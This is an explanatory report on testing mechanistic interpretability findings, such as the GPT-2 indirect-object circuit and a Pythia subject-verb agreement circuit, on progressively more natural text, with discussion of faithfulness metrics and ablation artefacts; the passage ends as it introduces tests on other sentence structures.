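# Testing interpretability findings on progressively more natural text

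## What the tests vary and what they measure

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts and how they work together. Language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. Researchers who study them focus mostly on attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and neurons, which transform the information at a single word. Each part produces numbers called activations for every input, and researchers can read or overwrite them while the model runs.

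A mechanistic claim ties some of these parts to something the model does. For example, a researcher might claim that one attention head carries the information that the subject is plural to the place where the model chooses the verb. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) start from a classic definition of a mechanistic explanation, which names the relevant parts, what each of them does, and how they fit together to produce the behaviour. They argue that many studies locate a part that matters but leave open what it does. Researchers use the term *circuit* for a subset of parts and connections that they claim carries out a particular task.

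Claims about a circuit usually cover a whole task, but the evidence usually comes from a few hundred sentences with the same structure. Researchers can test whether the finding holds more broadly by checking it on increasingly varied text.

### Why researchers start from templates

A *template* is a sentence frame with slots that researchers fill from word lists. The best-known template in interpretability is "When A and B went to the store, A gave a drink to", which the model should complete with B's name. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use a simpler template to study grammar, with pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are".

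A model does many things at once on any input, such as recognising English, detecting that a verb should come next, and favouring common words over rare ones. Nearly all of this is the same for both sentences in the pair. Only the subject's number differs, so any difference in the activations or the predicted verb must come from number.

Fixed positions also help. In Yao and colleagues' sentences, the subject is always at position 1, counting from zero, and the model always predicts the verb from position 4. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a noun split into two tokens would shift the positions after it. The researchers therefore use only single-token nouns and verbs, so they can average over 400 pairs and still know what each position contains. Scoring also needs no human judgement, because it only compares the probabilities of two verbs.

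A template can't test the effect of anything it holds constant. In sentences built like "The key to the cabinet", the subject is always the first noun and the second word. A head that carries the subject's number will therefore behave the same as one that carries the first noun's number on every sentence the template can produce. "In the cabinet the keys" would distinguish them because its first noun is singular and its subject is plural.

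Averaging also assumes that the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual workflow, in which researchers define a task, build a dataset for it, extract one circuit, and interpret that circuit as the mechanism for the task. This workflow doesn't include a check of that assumption, and it can return only one circuit even if the model uses two. This may be a problem even for agreement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, circuits for the same agreement task fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. A researcher who used templates from only one group would have missed the other group of circuits.

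### One sentence at five levels

In this report, *discovery prompts* are the sentences on which researchers found a mechanism, and the *level of naturalness* is how unconstrained the test text is. The field has no agreed ordering of these levels. The ordering below is used for convenience, because most studies cover only part of the range and comparing them requires a common scale.

| Level | Test sentence | Partner sentence |
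|---|---|---|
| Discovery prompts | The key to the cabinet | The keys to the cabinet |
| Same template, new words | The poster near the window | The posters near the window |
| New template or paraphrase | The key that opened the cabinet | The keys that opened the cabinet |
| Perturbed text | The key to the cabinet apparently | The keys to the cabinet apparently |
| Corpus text | Although the house burned down in 1911, the key to the cabinet in which she kept her letters | None, until someone writes one |

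(The last sentence is an invention in the style of an encyclopedia. Real *corpus text* consists of sentences that people wrote for some other purpose and researchers later collected.)

Putting new words into the original sentence template sacrifices the least control. Word positions stay the same, and the members of each pair still differ only in grammatical number. However, the vocabulary is less uniform. The model may have learned some of the nouns less well, some may split into several tokens, and some, like "sheep", have no distinct plural. A finding that fails this test depended partly on the particular words in the original list.

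Position numbers from the old template no longer apply in a new one. In "The key that opened the cabinet" the model predicts the verb from position 5, and researchers must decide which position in the new sentence corresponds to which in the old. That decision depends on the description being tested, since "look at the subject" is the right instruction only if the head does track subjects. It is also easy to change two things at once. In the present tense, the pair becomes "The key that opens" and "The keys that open", where the inner verb shows whether the subject is singular or plural, so the model no longer needs the noun. Paraphrases also vary in degree. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes a check with two versions of a rating prompt. One rewords the instruction, and the other also renames the fields, so that "Premise" becomes "Statement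 A". RAVEL, a benchmark for interpretability methods, covers both of these lower levels by scoring methods on unseen entities and prompts.

Inserted material that looks harmless to a reader can still complicate a test. Adding "apparently" doesn't change the grammar of the example, but the model now predicts the verb from an adverb instead of a noun. The agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues describe kept working under most of their perturbations but failed on templates with an appended adverb. Spelling errors are worse in one respect, because they break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. If the score drops, the researcher cannot immediately tell whether the mechanism works only on a narrow range of text or the input was damaged.

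A sentence from a corpus such as Wikipedia has no ready-made plural version to compare it with, so researchers must either write one, as Yao and colleagues did for sentences from the WikiText collection, or use a measure that doesn't need one. Length and topic also vary freely. A real sentence may signal number several times, through words like "both" or "each" or a later pronoun, and it may have more than one right continuation. For example, "had" fits after "the key to the cabinet" but can't be used to test agreement. Selection is also a problem, because researchers find usable sentences by searching the corpus for a pattern, and the stricter the pattern, the more the "natural" sentences resemble the template.

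### What "naturalistic" can mean

Papers use "natural" for at least three sorts of text: sentences that researchers wrote by hand to sound ordinary, sentences that a language model wrote on request, and sentences from a corpus. Vilas and colleagues set a more demanding standard when they ask that mechanisms explain behaviour under naturalistic conditions. They mean the prompts that users type, which vary much more than those in a controlled experiment.

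*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of testing on text written by a model. A probe is a small function that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations. The probe in this paper maps the activations for a set of objects into a space where the distance between two objects should show whether the text relates them directly, and the direction from one to the other should show which relation it is. For spatial layouts, the training text used sentences like "The ball is left of the plane" to describe 30 layouts in 20 ways each, with names from a pool of 13 objects.

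The researchers then replaced the 13 objects with 13 others (such as cats, dogs and trees instead of bags, balls and clocks). Separately, they reworded the relations, so that "to the left of" became "leftward of". They did the same in four other domains, such as family trees and metro maps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the new relation wordings lowered the scores modestly, and the new names lowered them substantially more, though still not to chance. A finding can therefore weaken more when the nouns change than when the phrasing changes, although the table above, which ranks text by how free it is, might suggest the opposite.

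In their last test, which was meant to be "naturalistic", a language model wrote descriptions of spatial layouts with varied wordings for the relations. The researchers also made a multilingual version in Italian, Spanish, French and English. The probe scored well above both chance and an untrained baseline, which is real evidence that it had not merely learned one phrasing, or even one language. This evidence is weaker than a corpus test would provide, because the generated text was written to describe layouts, whereas ordinary prose usually mentions spatial relations in passing. Beating chance is also a lower bar than keeping most of the original score.

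### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

*Activation patching* is the basic causal experiment. For example, researchers can run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and save the output of one attention head at the last word. They then run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and replace the head's output at the same point with the saved one. If the model's prediction shifts from "is" towards "are", the head was carrying information about grammatical number. The sentence that supplies the saved output is the *counterfactual input*. Some papers call the procedure an *interchange intervention*.

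In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the main argument for patching in values from another input. Unlike random noise or a constant, these are values that the patched part of the model does produce on some input. They also warn that the choice of counterfactual input largely defines the task. A patch from "The keys to the cabinet" isolates number, while one from "The lawyers near the window" mixes number with everything else that differs from the original sentence, and closely matched sentences are hard to find in free text.

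*Ablation* removes a part's information instead of exchanging it. Researchers can set the activation to zero, add noise, swap in the value from another input, or replace it with an average over a dataset, which is called mean ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the dataset and leaves the rest in place. If the average is over sentences of the form "The key to the cabinet", a fully ablated part still carries the information that a noun came first and a preposition followed. Averaging over Wikipedia removes most of that information. A circuit that looked complete on the template may therefore have relied on structure that the ablation never removed.

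*Faithfulness* puts a number on how much of the model's behaviour survives when researchers leave only the circuit intact and ablate the rest. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is some measure of the behaviour, and "empty" is the model with every part ablated. A common choice for m is the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the right and the wrong answer. At f = 0 the circuit recovers nothing beyond the empty model, and at f = 1 it matches the full model.

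Suppose that on the template sentences the full model scores the right verb 3.5 points above the wrong one. The difference is 0.5 with everything ablated and 2.9 with only the circuit intact, so f = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.80. If the same three differences on corpus sentences are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.1, then f = (1.1 − 0.5) / (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.40. The *share kept* is f at the new level divided by f on the discovery prompts, here 0.40 / 0.80, or one half. A *graded test* checks one finding at two or more levels, using the same measure at each. These definitions don't settle how large a share should count as success, but some written proposals set numerical pass marks.

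The formula has some quirks that show up more on natural text. It divides by the difference between the full and empty models' scores, so it becomes unstable when the full model barely manages the task. If that difference is only 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the circuit's score moves f by 0.5. Rai and colleagues note that f can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It rises above 1 when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen, for instance, when the circuit leaves out parts that push against the right answer. It falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than the empty model.

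Faithfulness also depends on the baseline, which changes with the type of ablation. If a different ablation in the first example had put the empty model at −3.0 and left the circuit's score at 2.9, faithfulness would have been 5.9 / 6.5, or 0.91, for the same circuit on the same sentences. In practice the circuit's score would probably change too. Miller and colleagues found that seemingly minor methodological choices like this changed faithfulness scores considerably, and they conclude that the scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit. Values of f from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and even within one paper the share kept is meaningful only if the ablation stayed the same from level to level.

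### Behaviour, component, role

"Does the finding hold on natural text?" contains three questions, and they can have different answers.

- Does the model still show the behaviour?
- Does the same component still matter for it?
- Does the description of what the component does still fit?

Behaviour is the easiest to check, since one only has to run the model and count correct answers. It also has to come first. Mueller and colleagues argue that a mechanistic analysis generally makes sense only where the model performs the task well on both the original and counterfactual inputs. If the model stops getting agreement right on long sentences, a low score for the agreement circuit on those sentences is weak evidence that the circuit was misidentified.

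Patching and ablation can test whether the component still matters, which success at the task is not enough to show. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares sums in numerals with sums in verbal formats. Models almost always got a verbal problem wrong when they did not engage their circuit for numerals, and sometimes got it wrong even when they did. In that setting, the circuit seems close to necessary but is clearly not sufficient. The GPT-2 small result above suggests that a model may also keep performing a task by using a different set of components.

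The role of a component is the hardest of the three to test and the easiest to skip. In the earlier example, a head might track either the subject or the first noun. Ablating it on "In the cabinet the keys" could change the model's prediction whichever it tracks, so the head would pass as a component that still matters. Only the direction of the change would reveal its role. If the head pushes towards "is", it was never tracking subjects, and the original description was wrong even though the patching results were right. Vilas and colleagues make a similar point about behaviour. Different underlying capacities can produce the same outputs, and a model may sort pictures of animals from pictures of objects by the background.

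### Two early warnings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave one of the first clear demonstrations that a description can depend on the test text, and it did so without templates. The paper examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A popular way to label a neuron, then and now, is to run a large body of text through the model, pull out the sentences on which the neuron is most active, and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that such labels can mislead, because a neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex.

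The same effect held for weighted sums of many neurons' activations. Anyone who relies on a single corpus can find a convincing label and have no reason to doubt it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the narrow range of English sentences that any common corpus covers. They recommend looking at several datasets.

The finding concerns a neuron's role, not whether the neuron affects BERT's output. It does weaken the case for treating corpus text as the natural endpoint for testing, because a description of a neuron that fits Wikipedia may fail on novels.

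Researchers often simplify an attention head before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) put such simplified heads back into the model and measured how often the modified model made the same prediction as the original, on both familiar and new data.

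The researchers first trained tiny transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The model had to supply the right closing bracket for an opening one at least ten positions back. In this setup, "new" has an exact meaning. If "(){}" is in the training data, then "[]()" has a familiar structure with different brackets, while a string whose pattern of opening and closing never occurred in training has a new structure. The original model was nearly perfect on both. The researchers then reduced the vectors that determine the second layer's attention from 32 dimensions to four. The simplified model still agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar structures, but deviated considerably on new ones. When it made mistakes, it tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. The simplification had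 preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost precision about the depth itself, and this was good enough for familiar structures.

Studying only a simplified model can also lead someone to overestimate the original. When the researchers made the head attend only to the top-scoring bracket instead of spreading its attention, the simplified model tracked the original closely except on nesting deeper than in training, where it did slightly better.

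In a more realistic test, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character in Java functions, then tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time, and agreement with the original model was consistently higher on Java than on the unseen languages. The gap was largest where the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head that seems to help copy such words reduced agreement on them to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on an unseen language, about 0.81 of the Java figure.

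The models are small, and the researchers simplified single heads rather than whole circuits. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps, but they did not try it. They also compare this work to neuroscience, where researchers studied the retina for decades using bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which no experiment with bars and grids could have revealed.

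The gap did not appear on Java functions with deeper nesting than in training. The simplified heads did no worse on these than on ordinary Java, although deeper nesting had caused trouble with the artificial brackets. Friedman and colleagues suspect that in code written by people, the type of a bracket correlates with other things nearby, so the model has more than one way to get it right. If so, natural text can make a simplified account look better than an artificial test would, because the other cues make up for whatever the account leaves out.

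## The indirect-object circuit on sentences it was not found on

Friedman and colleagues altered single heads in small models they had trained themselves. Other researchers have tested a whole circuit from a general-purpose language model on new sentences. The circuit performs *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task with two people, a store and a drink. Miller and colleagues describe it as the most studied circuit in the literature, and the MIB benchmark includes the task.

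Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, so head 8.6 is head 6 in layer 8.

### How the circuit picks a name

An IOI sentence introduces two people and then mentions one of them again. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object.

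Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, including "While [B] and [A] were commuting to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They filled the slots from lists of 100 first names and 20 common words, all one token long, and used each template with the first two names in either order. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 points on average.

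Their explanation is a three-step algorithm. The model finds all the names so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The circuit uses 26 heads to do this:

- *Duplicate Token heads* work at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where.
- *Previous Token heads* and *Induction heads* arrive at the same record by a longer route, through the word that follows the first "John".
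- *S-Inhibition heads* work at the final "to". They read the record from the second "John" and turn the Name Mover heads away from John.
- *Name Mover heads* attend to the names and copy the one they attend to into the prediction, which is now "Mary".

Two *Negative Name Mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to, and researchers have since examined one on web text. Eight *Backup Name Mover heads* take over if the regular Name Movers are knocked out. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the circuit's logit difference fell by only 5%.

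To test the circuit, the researchers mean-ablated everything outside it. They took the averages from sentences in the same template with three different names instead of a repeated one, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They also defined the circuit by word position, so a Duplicate Token head stays intact at the second "John" and takes its average value at every other word. They kept 1.1% of all head-position combinations.

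The circuit alone gave a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. Unlike the formula in the previous section, this ratio of circuit to model doesn't subtract the score of the fully ablated model.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, with weaker results. If it does, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave the two with similar scores. The scores were similar when they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the sets that made the scores differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. This suggests that the circuit was missing parts even on the prompts it was found on.

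### Repeating both names

The algorithm cannot choose a name if both names occur twice, because its second step discards both. Wang and colleagues used this to build harder prompts by adding a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the original. GPT-2 small's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not hurt performance, so the drop came from repeating "Mary".

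That is good evidence that the model relies on detecting repetition. But the model still got more than three quarters of these sentences right, which is a problem for the algorithm. Wang and colleagues left open how the isolated circuit would behave on them.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran that test on two variants of the original templates, with 200 prompts for each. *DoubleIO* adds a clause such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so each name occurs twice. *TripleIO* adds another, such as "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and John twice. The three-step algorithm would again discard both names. Nainani and colleagues also consider a version in which the model suppresses only the most frequent name, which would make it output "John" on TripleIO.

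The circuit did neither.

| Sentences | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model got steadily worse as Mary's name was repeated, while the isolated circuit hardly changed. On TripleIO, the circuit's preference for the right name was more than two and a half times as strong as that of the full model, which the circuit is meant to explain.

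The share of the model's performance that the circuit keeps is 1.44 on DoubleIO and 2.89 on TripleIO. The circuit stays accurate on sentences where the model does worse, so it describes the model less well than a circuit that got worse along with it. A test that checks only for a drop would still pass both results.

### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced this result to the way researchers isolate the circuit. They call the effect *S2 Hacking*, after S2, the usual label for the subject's second mention.

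In an original IOI sentence, only John's name occurs twice, so the second "John" is the only place where the model can detect a repeated name. The circuit therefore keeps the path that runs from that word through the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and the test replaces the signals on paths from all other words with averages. In a DoubleIO sentence, the full model also detects repetition at the second "Mary", so one signal steers it away from John and the other away from Mary. Because the ablation removes the signal from "Mary", the S-Inhibition heads in the isolated circuit receive only John's repetition. They turn the Name Movers away from John, and the circuit outputs "Mary".

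The attention of individual heads supports this explanation. For each head, the researchers divided its attention to the word that leads to the right answer by its attention to the word that leads to the wrong one. In the full model, the ratio was close to 1 for Duplicate Token head 3.0, Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and S-Inhibition head 8.6, so these heads attended about equally to the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, all four attended more to John's repetition, with a ratio above 2 for head 8.6. S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attended much more to John's repetition even in the full model. This may be why GPT-2 small still ranks the right name above the wrong one on about 89% of DoubleIO sentences.

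S2 Hacking can't show up on the original templates, because no other name there is repeated and the averaging removes nothing that competes with John. This is an example of the dependence on ablation that Miller and colleagues describe. The ablation relied on a fact about the templates, namely which word would be the repeated name, and this was harmless until the sentences changed.

### Is it still the same circuit?

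The high scores on the variants are therefore an artefact of isolating the circuit. Nainani and colleagues still conclude that the circuit generalizes well, based on a different experiment in which they looked for the circuits GPT-2 small actually uses on DoubleIO and TripleIO.

They started from the original circuit and restored some of the paths that the test had averaged out. For DoubleIO, restoring ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" lowered the logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, for a faithfulness of 0.77. Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference. TripleIO needed the same ten connections plus ten more for the third "Mary", for a faithfulness of 0.79.

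They then repeated Wang and colleagues' original search, which measures how much each head affects later heads or the final prediction. The same Name Mover and S-Inhibition heads stood out, and no new head had a large enough effect to be included. The Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads also mattered again, but their influence from the second "Mary" was reversed, tending to suppress the right answer.

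The paper summarizes this as an overlap of 100% of the heads and 92% and 85% of the connections. The 100% is a real finding, because the search could have turned up new heads and did not. The connection figures are less informative, because the researchers kept all 110 original connections and added 10 or 20, which makes the overlap 110/120 or 110/130. These figures measure how many connections the researchers had to add, but they don't show whether every original connection is still needed.

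Two circuits can also share most of their connections and still behave differently. The original circuit contains 92% of the DoubleIO circuit's connections, yet their logit differences on the same sentences are more than one point apart. Conversely, circuits with different connections can behave similarly. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. Although the connections differed, circuits found on one group of words worked broadly on the others, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things.

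Nainani and colleagues also argue that most heads in the isolated circuit attend to much the same words on the variants as on the original sentences. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the ablation has blocked the signal from the second "Mary", the later heads receive nearly the same information as on the originals and would be expected to behave the same way. In the full model, where nothing is blocked, several heads changed their attention more, notably the Name Movers.

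The three-step algorithm fares worst. It can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, which depends partly on their order. On DoubleIO, the full model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did. Nainani and colleagues link this to Previous Token head 2.2, which attends about twice as strongly to whichever name came first. Order may also matter when only one name is repeated. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI sentence and finds that the circuits group by name order.

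GPT-2 small seems to reuse the heads, which is a real form of generalization. But the circuit Wang and colleagues described needs new connections to carry over, and the algorithm they proposed for it is incomplete. All of this evidence comes from templates. DoubleIO and TripleIO change how often a name occurs but barely change the rest of the wording.

### Failures that an average hides

A circuit can also fail on the sentences it was found on. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, kept the IOI template and looked for the sentences on which the circuit's output differs most from the model's.

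They measured the departure with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero only if they are identical. It covers every word the model could predict, not just the two names. They filled in the parts outside the circuit with values from a second sentence instead of averages. They ran a million sentence pairs in which the second had the same place and object as the first but different names, as in the original dataset. The mean divergence was 0.59 and the median 0.42. The maximum was 8.83, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

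In one of the worst cases, an ordinary-looking sentence says that Stephen and Jacob "had a lot of fun at the house" and that Jacob gives a necklace to someone. GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen" as the recipient, while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with great confidence. The ten worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list all use the "had a lot of fun" wording, and in seven of them the gift is a kiss or a necklace, though these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they have not identified those parts.

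They also ran a stricter version in which the second sentence could have any place and any object. If the original description is right, this should make little difference, because none of the heads' supposed roles involves places or objects. But the mean divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15, and in eight of the ten worst cases the circuit's top prediction was "them". Some of the increase may have little to do with choosing between the names, since the place and the object can affect how likely the model is to continue with "the" or "them". The test is also stricter than the original one. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuit at 0.96 with averages and 0.64 with values from three-name sentences.

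An average can hide failures like these because they are rare. If 999 sentences have a divergence of 0.58 and one has a divergence of 8.83, the mean is 0.59. A small sample may miss such a sentence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many random sentences researchers need to set an upper bound on the divergence. With the margins they chose, it takes about 1,050 samples to be 95% confident that the bound covers 99% of sentences, and more than 31,000 to be 99.9% confident that it covers 99.9%.

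Averaging the logit difference can also hide mismatches between the circuit and the model, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model scores +4 on one sentence and −1 on another, while the circuit scores +2 and +1. Both average 1.5, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly, even though the model gets the second sentence wrong and the circuit gets it right.

Zhang and colleagues found something like this with the IOI circuit. They split sentences of the original kind by whether GPT-2 small got them right. When they replaced the rest of the model's activations with averages, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's mistakes, the circuit chose the right name. Mistakes are rare on these templates (225 in a test set of 26,000), so they barely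 affect the average over all sentences.

Zhang and colleagues searched for heads that the circuit leaves out and restored them at selected word positions, making 63 additions. On the test set, the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the sentences the model got right fell by only 0.4 percentage points. The original circuit therefore mainly explains how GPT-2 small succeeds at IOI. Models usually make more mistakes on more natural text, as GPT-2 small did on DoubleIO, so a circuit that mainly explains a model's successes covers less of its behavior there.

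### Thirty-four hand-written sentences

The IOI experiment that moves furthest from templates uses partly trained models. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of models whose developers released 154 snapshots from each model's training. Fully trained Pythia models do well on IOI, but for a period early in training they choose the repeated name more often than the other name, so their accuracy falls below the 50% expected from guessing.

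Dahiya and Blondin explain this dip with the same two operations that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Some heads already copy the repeated name into the prediction, but suppression of that name has barely begun. In the model with 160 million parameters, the head that later does most to suppress the repeated name gives less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention at the low point. A thousand training steps later, it gives 85%. When they copied this head's final parameters into the early model, the logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, about 35% of the way to its final value.

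They also patched the second mention with activations from a sentence in which that name is not repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.95 at the low point and lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random values of the same size had almost the same effects, so the experiment shows where the important information is but not what it is.

The dip in accuracy also appeared on new templates. For the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy at the low point was 31.7% on the main prompts, 30.0% on new templates with familiar names, and 34.2% with both new templates and new names. Dahiya and Blondin then wrote sentences individually, with varied syntax, and kept the 34 that passed their checks. They tested three sizes of Pythia on these sentences, at the low point and at the end of training.

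| Pythia model | Accuracy at low point, templates | Accuracy at low point, hand-written | Effect of patch at low point, hand-written | Effect of patch after training, hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 31.7% | 2.9% | +0.88 | −2.15 |
| 410 million | 29.3% | 14.7% | +0.34 | −3.90 |
| 1 billion | 36.3% | 14.7% | +0.40 | −1.57 |

The reversal appears at every model size, and none of the confidence intervals for the patching effects includes zero, so the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of the templates. But the effects did change in size. For the smallest model, the patch kept 93% of its template effect at the low point but only 52% at the end of training. The wrong preference was also much stronger on the hand-written sentences, where an accuracy of 2.9% means one right answer out of 34, compared with about 11 expected at the template rate.

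The hand-written sentences still have the structure of the task. Each mentions one name once and the other twice, and both names are single tokens. Dahiya and Blondin varied the wording but kept the number of mentions fixed, whereas Nainani and colleagues varied the mentions within fixed wording. Ordinary prose varies both. On these sentences, Dahiya and Blondin tested only the model's choices and the patch at the second mention, not the copying and suppressing heads that make up the explanation. They claim only robustness to varied syntax, writing that "broader natural-text generalisation remains a separate question".

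## A subject–verb agreement circuit, from templates to Wikipedia sentences

None of these IOI experiments used sentences from a corpus. Yao and colleagues tested a single subject–verb agreement circuit at all five levels of naturalness, from the template on which they found it to sentences from Wikipedia, and concluded that the circuit is general.

Most of Dahiya and Blondin's paper is about training. Pythia-1b, the largest of the three models they tested, learned agreement within the first 2% of its training, but the parts responsible kept changing long after that. Early on, two heads in the last layer carried the subject's number to the verb. Later, a head in layer 13 did most of this, and fewer neurons were involved. The circuit discussed here comes from the fully trained model.

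The discovery prompts are all about people, unlike the example "The key to the cabinet". The researchers combined 16 nouns, such as "guard" and "senator", with six prepositions, such as "near" and "in front of", to make prompts like "The guard near the doctors". Here the model should continue with "is", "was" or "has" rather than "are", "were" or "have". The second noun, called the distractor, can be singular or plural, so copying the number of the nearest noun doesn't reliably work.

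Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs of these sentences to find the circuit and 192 new pairs, built from the same words, to score it. The model got both sentences right in 94.8% of the new pairs. Its mistakes all involved a distractor whose number differed from the subject's.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Ten of the circuit's neurons, in layers 1 to 12, work at the subject. They respond strongly to plural nouns and stay close to zero for singular nouns and words that are not nouns, so the circuit seems to mark plurals and treat the singular as a default. Head 13.7 moves this information to the last word before the verb, where eight neurons in the final two layers turn it into a preference for a verb form. Only three of the eight favour the right form, and ablating the other five, which work against it, makes the model's preference for the right verb 24.7% stronger.

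The researchers built this circuit partly by hand. They first ranked neurons with relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron pushes the model towards the right verb. They then added a few neurons from an earlier analysis that used *distributed alignment search* (DAS). DAS learns from labelled patching experiments which directions in activation space carry a chosen variable, in this case grammatical number. This gave 21 candidates, and the researchers dropped three because removing them made little difference to the scores.

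Yao and colleagues excluded head 15.2 and some neurons at the preposition from the circuit, although these also carry number information. They also excluded the neurons in layer 0, because ablating that layer at the subject badly damaged the model's predictions. They suspect that layer 0 creates the number information and that their circuit only transports it. They present the circuit as one route through the model, not as the complete mechanism.

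### Necessity and sufficiency

The scores are based on the *agreement gap*, G, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's, averaged over all sentences. On the discovery template, G is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. If the subject changes from singular to plural but the formula still divides the singular verb's probability by the plural verb's, G becomes −3.48.

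*Necessity* measures how much of the gap disappears when the researchers replace the circuit's activations with averages:

necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

*Sufficiency* measures how far the prediction moves when they give the circuit the activations it has on the partner sentence:

sufficiency = (G − G after patching) / (G − G on the partner) = (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96 = 83%

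A sufficiency of 50% would bring the average gap here to zero, with neither verb form favored. At 83%, the patched model gives "are" a clearly higher probability than "is" after "The guard near the doctors".

Necessity and sufficiency both differ from faithfulness, which requires ablating everything outside the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which Yao and colleagues build on, pairs faithfulness with *completeness*, the share of the behaviour that survives when researchers ablate the circuit itself. Necessity is roughly the reverse of completeness. Sufficiency is a weaker test than faithfulness because the rest of the model keeps running. A score of 83% shows that the circuit can control the verb, but not that 18 neurons and a head could produce agreement by themselves.

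Two checks on the discovery template support the choice of neurons. Combining the head with all the neurons in the same layers and positions, instead of just the chosen ones, raises each measure by only five percentage points, even though it uses more than 6,000 times as many neurons. When the researchers left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other neurons' activations with those from random sentences, the gap stayed at about 3.5, even if those sentences had the opposite grammatical number.

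However, the head accounts for most of the circuit's effect. It reaches 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency alone, and the 18 neurons add 11 and 15 points. DAS narrowed the head's contribution to one direction out of 256. Patching that direction alone gave a sufficiency of about 71%, while patching the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. High scores on new sentences may therefore mostly reflect the head, which makes them weaker evidence about whether the same neurons matter there.

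### Other sentence structures

Yao and colleagues next tested the circuit on three templates they had not used to find it and on Wikipedia sentences from the WikiText collection.

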